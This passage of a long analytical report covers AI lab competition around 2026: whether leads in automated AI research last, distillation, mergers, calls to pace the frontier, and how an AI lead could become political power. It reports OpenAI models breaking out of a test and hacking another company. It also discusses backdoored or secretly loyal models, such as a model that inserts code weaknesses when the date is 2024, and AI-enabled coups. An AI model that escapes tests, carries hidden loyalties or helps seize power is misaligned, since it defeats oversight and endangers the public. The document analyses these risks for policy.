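Companies that are already in trouble may also be more likely to merge. xAI was losing money and needed better coding data, which gave it reasons to join SpaceX and work with Cursor. If so, simply comparing companies that merged with those that didn't would make mergers look worse than they are.

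The loss of staff is hard to interpret for a related reason. If xAI's researchers left because of the mergers, their departure is a drawback of pooling and belongs in the comparison, but if they would have left anyway, it makes pooling look less useful than it is. The effects of Musk's management are also hard to separate from those of pooling. His companies built Colossus in 122 days, which helped them get chips early, but they filled it with a mixture of chips that made training difficult. Both the speed and the mistake may be results of how he runs his companies, and another owner with the same resources might not have built as quickly or made the same mistake.

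The mergers are also too recent for a fair test. Artificial Analysis published Grok 4.7's score seven months after SpaceX acquired xAI and about a month after SpaceX bought Cursor. Anthropic's September models ran partly on capacity it had booked 12 to 18 months earlier. If SpaceX's acquisitions take as long to produce results, most of the benefit would appear in 2027 for xAI and later for Cursor. SpaceX's rivals will be adding resources in the meantime, which will also affect how long any lead lasts.

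Finally, the index measures how good a company's released models are, but the claim about recursive self-improvement is about how quickly a company improves the models it uses internally. A company with a low score could be improving faster than the leader. It could also be keeping its best model for its own researchers, as Anthropic has done. METR has measured the pace of improvement from inside only one of the five companies, and that company did not have the most pooled resources.

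## Whether rivals catch up

A company that improves its AI faster than anyone else stays ahead only if its discoveries stay inside the company. If they reach rivals within a few months, its research spending advances those rivals too. The debate over which would happen is older than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI could improve itself enough to surpass the rest of the world. The e-book of the debate also includes a transcript of their second round, held in person in 2011.

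Yudkowsky thought one team could pull far ahead of its rivals, possibly within weeks or less. He believed that intelligence depends on a small number of deep insights. He argued that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference, since human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains, yet humans went to the Moon. A small team might find the last missing insight, and its AI would then use each improvement to make the next one. He also expected the gains to stay with that team, because AIs with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned.

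Hanson expected AI to develop more like farming or industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with the path from gears to steam engines to railways, in which many inventors built on each other's work. Hanson thought that an AI's abilities would come mostly from a vast stock of knowledge, and that any one team could produce only a small part of it. He therefore expected teams that traded improvements to beat teams that kept them secret.

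He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that secretly makes tools to help it make better tools, and plans to emerge once it can outcompete everyone. He compared it to the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart's team used its own inventions to improve its work, but it never left the rest of the computer industry behind.

The two arguments rest on opposite answers to three questions:

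| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do big gains come from? | A few deep insights | Many small pieces of knowledge | Mixed |
| Can one team's gains feed back strongly enough to run away? | Yes | No, one team is too small a part of the whole | Very uncertain |
| Can others copy the gains quickly? | Hardly | Yes | Plentiful, and mostly on Hanson's side |

The Transformer was a deep insight of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with much of the past decade's gain in efficiency. But Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it, so even a very large insight can spread to rivals. The estimate of 0.6 for the feedback loop's strength is too uncertain to settle the question.

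The evidence on copying comes from years in which people did most of the research. Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that does the research itself, so it could still come true even though AI companies have so far found it easy to copy each other.

### How knowledge reaches rivals

Papers are the most open channel, and they can help rivals without containing every detail. Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, and some used several times less computing power.

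Methods spread between companies when researchers change jobs or gossip. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France. However, the richest companies can usually pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff moves may therefore help the leaders as much as their rivals.

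Rivals can study open models and train them further, as Cursor did with Kimi. Open models have also made it easier to enter the field. According to an assessment that Willison (2025) published, many Chinese companies needed only about six months to get close to the best open models, and some had not started building large models until after DeepSeek's success.

A company can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called *distillation*. This contradicts Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs from different teams could not share what they had learned. DeepSeek passed its R1 model's reasoning skills on to models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and this can be done with about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way.

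Distillation works less well on much smaller models. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. A company that wants strong reasoning across many tasks will probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning.

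Finally, AI companies share suppliers. A better Nvidia chip helps every company that can buy it, and a data supplier that learns to build good training environments for one customer can build similar ones for other customers.

These channels help a weaker company catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If all three learn the same new method, Anthropic still has ten times as much computing power. Epoch AI finds that leaders also learn from followers through staff moves and imitation, and that distillation is the only channel that clearly favours the follower. Distillation might let a company reach a given capability with several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it.

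Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. OpenAI had already released better models by then, so Moonshot was still behind.

### How far behind the rivals are

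The leading AI companies' closest rivals are each other. They also compete with the makers of open models, most of them Chinese, which have much less computing power.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates. The same method gave a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

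This test is lenient because it counts an open model as caught up if it has at least a 5 percent chance of being better. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The stricter test fits better with the average gap in scores, which was 8 points, or a little over six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 15 points a year.

Several organisations have published newer figures. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI both tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and Epoch AI lists its result in *Open-weight models*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares Chinese models with American ones across dozens of tests.

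| Date | Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Best open model and the frontier | Raschka | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Chinese and American models | 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months |

The figures don't form a clear trend because they come from different tests and use different definitions of catching up. The British institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the gap in cyberattack ability seemed to be closing in the first half of 2026. But CAISI, its American counterpart, tested the same leading open model, GLM-5.2, and still found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed models.

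Forecasts of the lag can go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot released a model ten weeks later that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks did not necessarily test cyberattack capabilities, and the lag Epoch AI measured in October was within Amodei's range.

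Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their makers work harder to score well on the public ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite its high scores in early 2025. But they found that by August 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

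Among the leaders, the top position changes much faster. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counted models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. OpenAI therefore held first place for at least 194 days in a row, about four times as long as the median suggests.

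Many changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. The frontier gains only about 2 points in seven weeks, and the uncertainty range for a leading model's score is more than 10 points wide. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch AI's analysis of how long each model had led, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead by 0.3 points, so it would be more accurate to call the two models tied.

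Even with these corrections, no company has kept a long lead on the ECI since GPT-4. But every model that has led it since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Knowledge has spread enough to keep several companies close together at the top, but so far not enough for a company with far less computing power to take the lead.

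### How the same delay becomes a larger gap

Suppose a rival matches each of the leader's scores three months later. If the leader gains 15 ECI points a year, the rival trails by 3.75 points. If the leader gains 30 points a year, the rival still takes three months to match each score but trails by 7.5 points, because the leader improves more in that time.

| Leader's gain per year | Gap after a three-month delay | Extra training compute needed to close the gap | Time to reach the leader's present score at 15 points a year |
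|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 3.75 points | 1.8 times | 3 months |
| 30 points | 7.5 points | 3.2 times | 6 months |
| 60 points | 15 points | 10 times | 12 months |

The third column uses the earlier estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. At today's pace, a rival could make up for a three-month delay with less than twice the training compute, but it would need ten times as much if the leader were moving four times as fast.

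The last column shows a problem with describing a lag in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level from how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures give the first. In the second row, the leader passed the rival's present score three months ago, but the rival still gains only 15 points a year, so it needs six months to reach the leader's present score.

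In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a score that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher on the same index, and nobody knew how long GLM's makers would need to close that gap.

In the example so far, the rival also speeds up, three months after the leader. If instead the leader went from 15 to 30 points a year and the rival stayed at 15, the gap would grow from 3.75 to 18.75 points in a year, and the delay from three months to seven and a half.

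If the acceleration is self-sustaining, the leader's pace keeps rising, so the gap in points keeps growing even if the rival's delay does not. If the acceleration is temporary and the leader drops back to 15 points a year, a rival with a three-month delay will soon be only 3.75 points behind again. The leader's extra advantage would therefore be temporary, unless it used that time to do something its rivals could not undo.

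### What could stop rivals from catching up

If a company keeps its best models to itself, rivals cannot train on those models' outputs and may not know what is possible. Such training, called distillation, is what helps followers most, so withholding models would hurt followers more than other leading companies.

Secrecy about research methods would affect the leading companies too. Anthropic has already had most of the informative evidence in METR's study redacted. The copies of AlphaFold 2 and o1 suggest that secrecy delays rivals by months rather than years, but the original developers had already released both systems, so everyone knew what to aim for. If AI agents made most of the discoveries, fewer employees might understand those discoveries well enough to take them to another company.

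Tighter security has a similar effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. AI companies also hide much of the reasoning their models write before answering, which would be especially good training material. DeepSeek is reportedly finding distillation harder as a result.

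Some rivals also cannot buy the chips they need. Chinese companies rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US government tightened its rules in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases because of this, while data centres in the region have idle capacity. DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. 80,000 Hours puts America's AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Tom's Hardware estimates that the chip rules and the measures against distillation could together increase the lag of Chinese models to nine months.

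American officials and companies want a larger gap. Amodei has written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they can slow down without falling behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Most of these barriers would do little to separate Anthropic from OpenAI or Google. All three can buy Nvidia's chips, hire each other's researchers and build strong models without distillation. A nine-month lead over China would not widen the gaps between the American companies. To stay ahead, a single company would need a barrier that also holds back its richest rivals, such as a supply of chips they cannot match or a method they cannot work out.

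Faster AI research could become such a barrier. Epoch AI calls it a wildcard, because a company with more computing power can run more copies of the best AI researchers, which can widen its lead in capability even if its lead in computing power stays the same. Even a rival that knows exactly how to copy the leader may need three months to train a new model, and a leader with automated research would get much more done in that time than it does today.

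### What public rankings cannot show

All of these measurements are of models that outsiders can test, and a company's lead with its internal models could be quite different.

Suppose a rival releases a model two months after the leader released an equally good one. If both companies had used their models internally for three months first, the leader's real head start was also two months. If the leader had waited four months and the rival had released immediately, the head start was six months. If the rival had waited four months and the leader had released immediately, the rival was two months ahead. The gap between release dates therefore matches the real gap only if both companies wait equally long before releasing.

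Nobody outside the companies knows whether rivals catch up. METR has studied Anthropic's unreleased models, but no independent group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google. The objection that public rankings omit unreleased models is therefore correct, but it does not favour any particular company, because the company in second place could also have such a model.

Rankings still provide some evidence, because a released model shows that its maker had reached at least that level. A company that needed customers would also struggle to hide a growing internal lead for long. Each new release would beat the competition by more than the last, unless the company deliberately sold weaker models. A growing lead would have made the steps from one ECI leader to the next larger, but they became smaller between 2024 and mid-2026, as The Decoder notes.

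That period ended before Anthropic trained the models that METR studied in the autumn. The argument also depends on the company continuing to sell its best models. If it had enough money and chips to stop selling them, the public rankings could look as close as ever while its internal models moved further ahead.

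## Whether one company would go faster than several competing ones

Competition keeps several companies working on the same problems at once. If two of them merged, the combined company would have more chips, data and researchers than either had alone, so it might be able to automate its research sooner. But it would also have one fewer rival, so it might be in less of a hurry to do so.

### How merging affects ability

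Separate companies repeat each other's work. Suppose two companies each run 100 experiments, and 40 of one company's experiments duplicate the other's. Together they try 160 different things, whereas a merged company could try 200 on the same chips, or 25 percent more. Nobody knows the real overlap, because companies rarely publish their failures. Some discoveries already leak to rivals, who then don't have to repeat the work, so a merger would save less than it would if nothing leaked.

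Each company also trains its own leading model. If final training takes about 10 percent of research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, four companies with equal research compute would free only 7.5 percent of the combined total by training one model instead of four. They could instead use the same compute for a single run four times as large.

However, some of the repetition is useful. Suppose four companies each choose their own approach to a problem, and each approach has an independent 30 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 76 percent. A merged company that put everyone on its preferred approach would have to raise that approach's chance to 76 percent to do as well. It could continue all four, but its managers would have to fund three approaches they consider worse. If OpenAI had been part of Google, GPT would have needed the approval of Google's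 managers.

Integration has costs too, such as SpaceX's trouble with mismatched chips and the risk that researchers leave.

### The debate over a single Western project

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if all Western projects, which they take to be essentially American, merged into one or if all but the leader closed. Either would need substantial help from the US government. Pooled computing power would speed the project up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. They do not think anyone can yet tell which effect would be larger.

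A reader of the essay thinks the merged project would probably be slower, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and research priorities. Suppose three companies have equal computing power but progress at speeds of 0.7, 1 and 1.5 because some have better managers. The frontier then moves at 1.5, the speed of the fastest company. If λ, the overlap parameter in Ord's model, is 0.6, tripling the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. The merged company would therefore progress at 1.9 with average managers, faster than the best of the three, but at only 1.35 with the worst managers. A co-author of the essay tentatively agreed in reply that a merger was more likely to slow things down, but could imagine changing their mind if the central project had far more computing power.

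The effect on the race with China is just as uncertain. A faster American project could reduce racing, because a country with a large lead can pause later without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project meant to beat China, even with a long lead.

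Security matters because a thief who copied the model would get much of the benefit of the merger. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, become more numerous as a project grows. Davidson and Hadshar expect theft to become harder but more attractive, and they don't know which effect would be larger.

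They tentatively conclude that a single project would do more harm than good, but their main reason is the power it would hold rather than its speed. They also doubt that rising costs make a single project inevitable. Suppose it costs $100 billion to develop AGI and customers would pay $250 billion for it. Two companies that split the revenue equally would each make a profit of $25 billion, but if a third joined them, all three would lose money.

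### Arrow and Schumpeter on the incentive to innovate

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer, because the new product partly replaces one the monopolist already sells. Suppose an AI monopolist earns $6 billion a year from its current model and would earn $10 billion from a better one. It would gain only $4 billion a year, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain up to $10 billion. If developing the better model cost the equivalent of $7 billion a year, the newcomer would do it and the monopolist would not.

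Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms can pay for research out of their profits and expect to keep more of what it earns. Keeping the benefit is difficult in AI, where discoveries often reach rivals within months. Suppose a training method is worth $10 billion to the whole industry, but its inventor keeps only $3 billion because others copy it. No competing company would spend $5 billion to develop the method, but a company that owned the whole industry would.

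Arrow's result holds only if the monopolist doesn't expect someone else to launch the better model. If it does expect that, it stands to lose the $6 billion it already earns, so launching first is worth the full $10 billion to the monopolist as well. Schumpeter's point about profits matters less for today's leaders, since Anthropic's customers already pay enough to cover its research computing, even though it has no monopoly.

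A company without competitors could also raise its prices, serve fewer customers and use the freed-up chips for experiments, though it might not want to.

Both economists had ordinary products in mind, but the winner of a race to RSI might get a lasting lead. Suppose that lead is worth $1 trillion. A monopolist that reached RSI a month sooner would get the money a month sooner, which is worth about $4 billion at 5 percent interest. For one of two equal rivals, being a month faster might raise the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, which is worth $50 billion. A rival would therefore pay about 12 times as much as a monopolist to save the same month. If both rivals paid, their chances would return to 50 percent, but both would reach RSI sooner. They would do this even if the lead turned out to be temporary, as long as they had expected it to last.

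### Three possible mergers

The benefit of a larger training run is the easiest part of a merger to estimate. The table uses the earlier figures of 15 ECI points for ten times as much training compute and 15 points of progress a year. It optimistically assumes that the merged company can use all its training compute in one run.

| Merger | Size of the largest run | One-off gain | Equivalent progress at the recent pace |
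|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 2 times | 4.5 points | 3.6 months |
| The leader and a follower a tenth of its size | 1.1 times | 0.6 points | About 2 weeks |
| Four equal domestic companies | 4 times | 9 points | 7 months |

**Two equal rivals merge.** If OpenAI and Anthropic merged and the upheaval halved their pace for seven months, they would lose almost all of the gain in the table. After that, they would probably go somewhat faster than before, since they would repeat less work and still have to compete with Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The merged company could instead go slower than before if no third company were close enough to threaten it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will find it hard to catch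 up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, the merged company could slow down and still stay ahead.

If the leader bought a distant follower, its speed would hardly change, because a two-week gain could easily be lost in the reorganisation and the leader was not racing the follower anyway. The exception is when the follower owns something the leader lacks. For example, SpaceX had plenty of chips but a weaker model, so a leader that bought it might speed up a great deal, although Anthropic got many of those chips by renting them. The purchase could also slow the whole field down if the follower had a promising approach and the leader dropped it.

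If a government merged all domestic AI projects, progress would probably jump at first and then be slower than it would have been under competition. Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, so a US merger could double the American lead and leave the merged project with little reason to hurry. If the merger gained seven months and the pace then fell by 20 percent, the project would stay ahead of where separate companies would have been for almost three years. If the pace halved, it would stay ahead for 14 months. So if automated research was already close, a merger could bring it forward, but if it was far away, a merger could delay it. The slowdown might not happen if large experiments are the main bottleneck, because the pooled chips could then make up for the added bureaucracy. It might also not happen if China merged its own projects and caught up.

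### What the 2026 calls to slow down show about racing

If rivalry makes AI companies go faster than they would like, they should find it hard to slow down alone and want others to slow down with them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their statement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company.

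OpenAI's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders signed a letter calling for ways to pace AI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports a comment by Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee, that companies and countries by default have an interest in going as fast as possible. The signatories did not agree on the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

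Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if they both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players choose whether to pause. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and doubt about whether there is a prize. A larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreement, so a belief that RSI brings a lasting lead makes it harder to slow down.

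In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the employees' theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of progress. Competition law can forbid rivals to make such agreements, so he asked for a waiver, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

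These statements were easy to make, and each company had something to gain from them. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down keeps its lead, and a follower gets time to catch up. ETV Bharat points out that Amodei published his essay while METR was inside Anthropic gathering the data that showed Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The steps each company took on its own are better evidence.

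OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. So a company can slow down alone even when it has competitors.

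Competition may limit how much a company will slow down on its own, though. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Anthropic's new rule that a model which advances the frontier may not help to improve future models for the first 14 days after its training. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait takes up a third of the time until the next model, while a 60-day wait would often last until after the next model was finished. The difference between the two periods roughly indicates how much speed Anthropic is willing to give up alone, although Amodei argues that even 14 days prevents the tightest form of the loop.

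Governments are also racing. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on a limit on the speed of AI development.

Even if mergers left an American company with no domestic rivals, the government might still want it to hurry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that measures to slow AI development work only if they are international. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is more optimistic about acting at home first, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to draw on.

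### Whether fewer developers could slow down more easily

A slowdown needs the consent of every leading company. If each company independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two companies and 59 percent with five. A single company needs no agreement or antitrust waiver, and it has no domestic rivals to check on. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Checking is difficult because, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one using an existing model to answer questions.

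The objection to a single company is that the pace would depend on a few people. Distrust can keep several companies from slowing down, but a single company can also fail to slow down if its managers or the government do not want to. Nobody else at the frontier could show that a safer method worked. Davidson and Hadshar add that rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice. Altman has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two main risks, and he and Brockman argue that competition helps prevent it.

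Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has the same worry about leaving the decision to Amodei, whose company he thinks is winning the race. He agrees that competition pushes companies to take risks, but wants regulation rather than an industry that polices itself.

Common rules could slow several companies down without merging them. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central body could approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Unlike a merger, such rules would keep the companies' attempts independent and their chips separate. They would also reduce the reward for racing, as long as every frontier developer obeyed them.

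*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws of this kind, including a speed limit on RSI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says they may have a better chance after January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, warns that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with strict rules. If so, rules meant to slow the race would also leave fewer companies in it.

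## How a lead in self-improvement could become political power, and what could prevent it

A company with far better AI than anyone else would still not command an army or collect taxes. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use such AI to take control of a state. The leaders of the more than 200 coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010 needed some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A group with AI that could replace soldiers, officials and engineers would not need their consent.

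The argument is about future AI that can control robots and surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

### Three risk factors

An institution could build AI that openly obeys its leaders. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the president. If nobody has decided which comes first when the two conflict, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson explains that this could happen by mistake if an army treated autonomous robots like guns and tanks, which do whatever their operators want while the law holds the operators responsible. A president could then order the robots to stage a coup.

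AI could also have a hidden loyalty, seeming to serve everyone while working for one person. Anthropic's researchers have built a crude version, a model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when the year was 2024. Davidson thinks thorough testing would expose anything this simple, but a more capable model could hide its loyalty better. If AI did a company's research, the chief executive could tell it to make the next model secretly loyal. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those the company sells to the army.

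The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, which means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else.

Only exclusive access depends directly on a lead in self-improvement. Nobody has exclusive access if rivals have equally strong AI, because people who want to prevent a coup can use that AI too. But an army could train robots to obey the president even if ten companies sold equally good AI, and an executive at the fifth-best company could secretly build a loyalty into its models.

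A lead does make the other two dangers worse. Auditors may miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI is much weaker than the company's. A president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army. Forethought therefore thinks the risk is significantly higher with one leading project, but still serious with several.

### From automated research to power

The path from a research lead to political power has five steps, and each has its own conditions:

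| Step | What must hold |
|---|---|
| 1. AI takes over a company's research | It can do the hardest parts as well, such as choosing what to try |
| 2. The company pulls far ahead | Its progress speeds up more than its rivals' progress, and they cannot copy it in time |
| 3. A few people gain exclusive access | The company withholds its best AI, and its leaders can use it without others noticing |
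| 4. The AI gives them an advantage in weapons, hacking or politics | Its skill at AI research carries over to these fields, or helps the company train models for them quickly |
| 5. The advantage becomes control of a state | The group commands enough force or support before others react |

If each step had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole path would have about a 3 percent chance. At 80 percent per step, it would have about a 33 percent chance. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a single cause, such as very fast progress, could raise several of them at once.

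Davidson expects the second step to be quick. He argues that even a company only slightly ahead would get a large boost in speed from automating research first, and that for perhaps a year no rival would have a comparable system. This requires leads to last longer under automation than they have so far, because a rival that automated its research a month later would soon get a similar boost.

At the third step, the danger comes from the people in charge of the company rather than the company as a whole. Many employees can use a company's newest models today because they need them for their work. Once AI does the research, the company no longer has that reason to give many people access. Executives might demand unmonitored access for themselves, arguing that monitoring makes them less productive or creates legal risk. They would also control the chips. Davidson estimates that a leading company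 could run hundreds of millions of AI workers as good as top human experts. An executive who secretly diverted 1 percent of the computing power would have the equivalent of a million people planning how to seize power, and research would hardly slow down.

The fourth step is easier in some fields than in others. Hacking is close to programming, which AI research requires, so a company that led in AI research would probably lead in hacking too. Developing weapons requires physical tests, and political strategy depends on how real people respond. These broad capabilities may lag behind the narrow ones that speed up research.

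At the last step, the group could use its advantage in several ways. It could hack the army's autonomous weapons, but only if the army already has many of them. The attack would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons, because they might share the same weaknesses. The group could also secretly design and build its own weapons, which would require factories and materials. Or it could use AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and discredit opponents, which would work only if AI turns out to be much better at politics than people are. A group using force might not need to defeat the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

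### The slower route

A company could gain political power without a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a hypothetical future in which AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032. The president wants to block a merger that would put 60 percent of the computing power for American AI under one company. The government's AI council uses an AI that runs on systems from one of the merging companies and subtly favours that company. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the president's proposal fails.

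In this scenario, the company gains influence without breaking into anything, because the government depends on it for advice as well as money. If every agency used the same model, a small bias in it would skew all their decisions in the same direction. If agencies used models from three companies, they could at least compare the answers.

Governments that live on oil money instead of taxing their citizens often become less accountable to them, and Forethought expects tax revenue from AI to have a similar effect. This would weaken voters but not necessarily strengthen the company, because a government that needs a company's taxes has a reason to control it as well as to protect it. The company has more leverage if it can withhold something the government cannot replace. The Pentagon, for example, kept using Claude for months after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though other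 companies sold similar models. If one company's AI were years ahead, the government would have no comparable model to switch to.

A company could also use this dependence to influence the rules it has to follow. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could run a separate lobbying campaign for each member of Congress, with tailored arguments and help with re-election. Today, the number of skilled lobbyists limits such work. It is unclear how much the extra lobbying would achieve, since politicians may learn to ignore it and rival companies can lobby too.

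Finally, large projects would need fewer people, so fewer could refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Employees can leak documents, go on strike, quit or publicly ask for ways to slow the race, as many did in July 2026. A company that had replaced most of its researchers with AI would have far fewer employees who could do this, and could more easily ignore them.

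Gaining power slowly, through a government's dependence on one supplier, requires a smaller lead than a coup does, but the lead has to last. A government takes years to rebuild its work around one supplier, and it becomes less dependent if a competitor catches up in the meantime.

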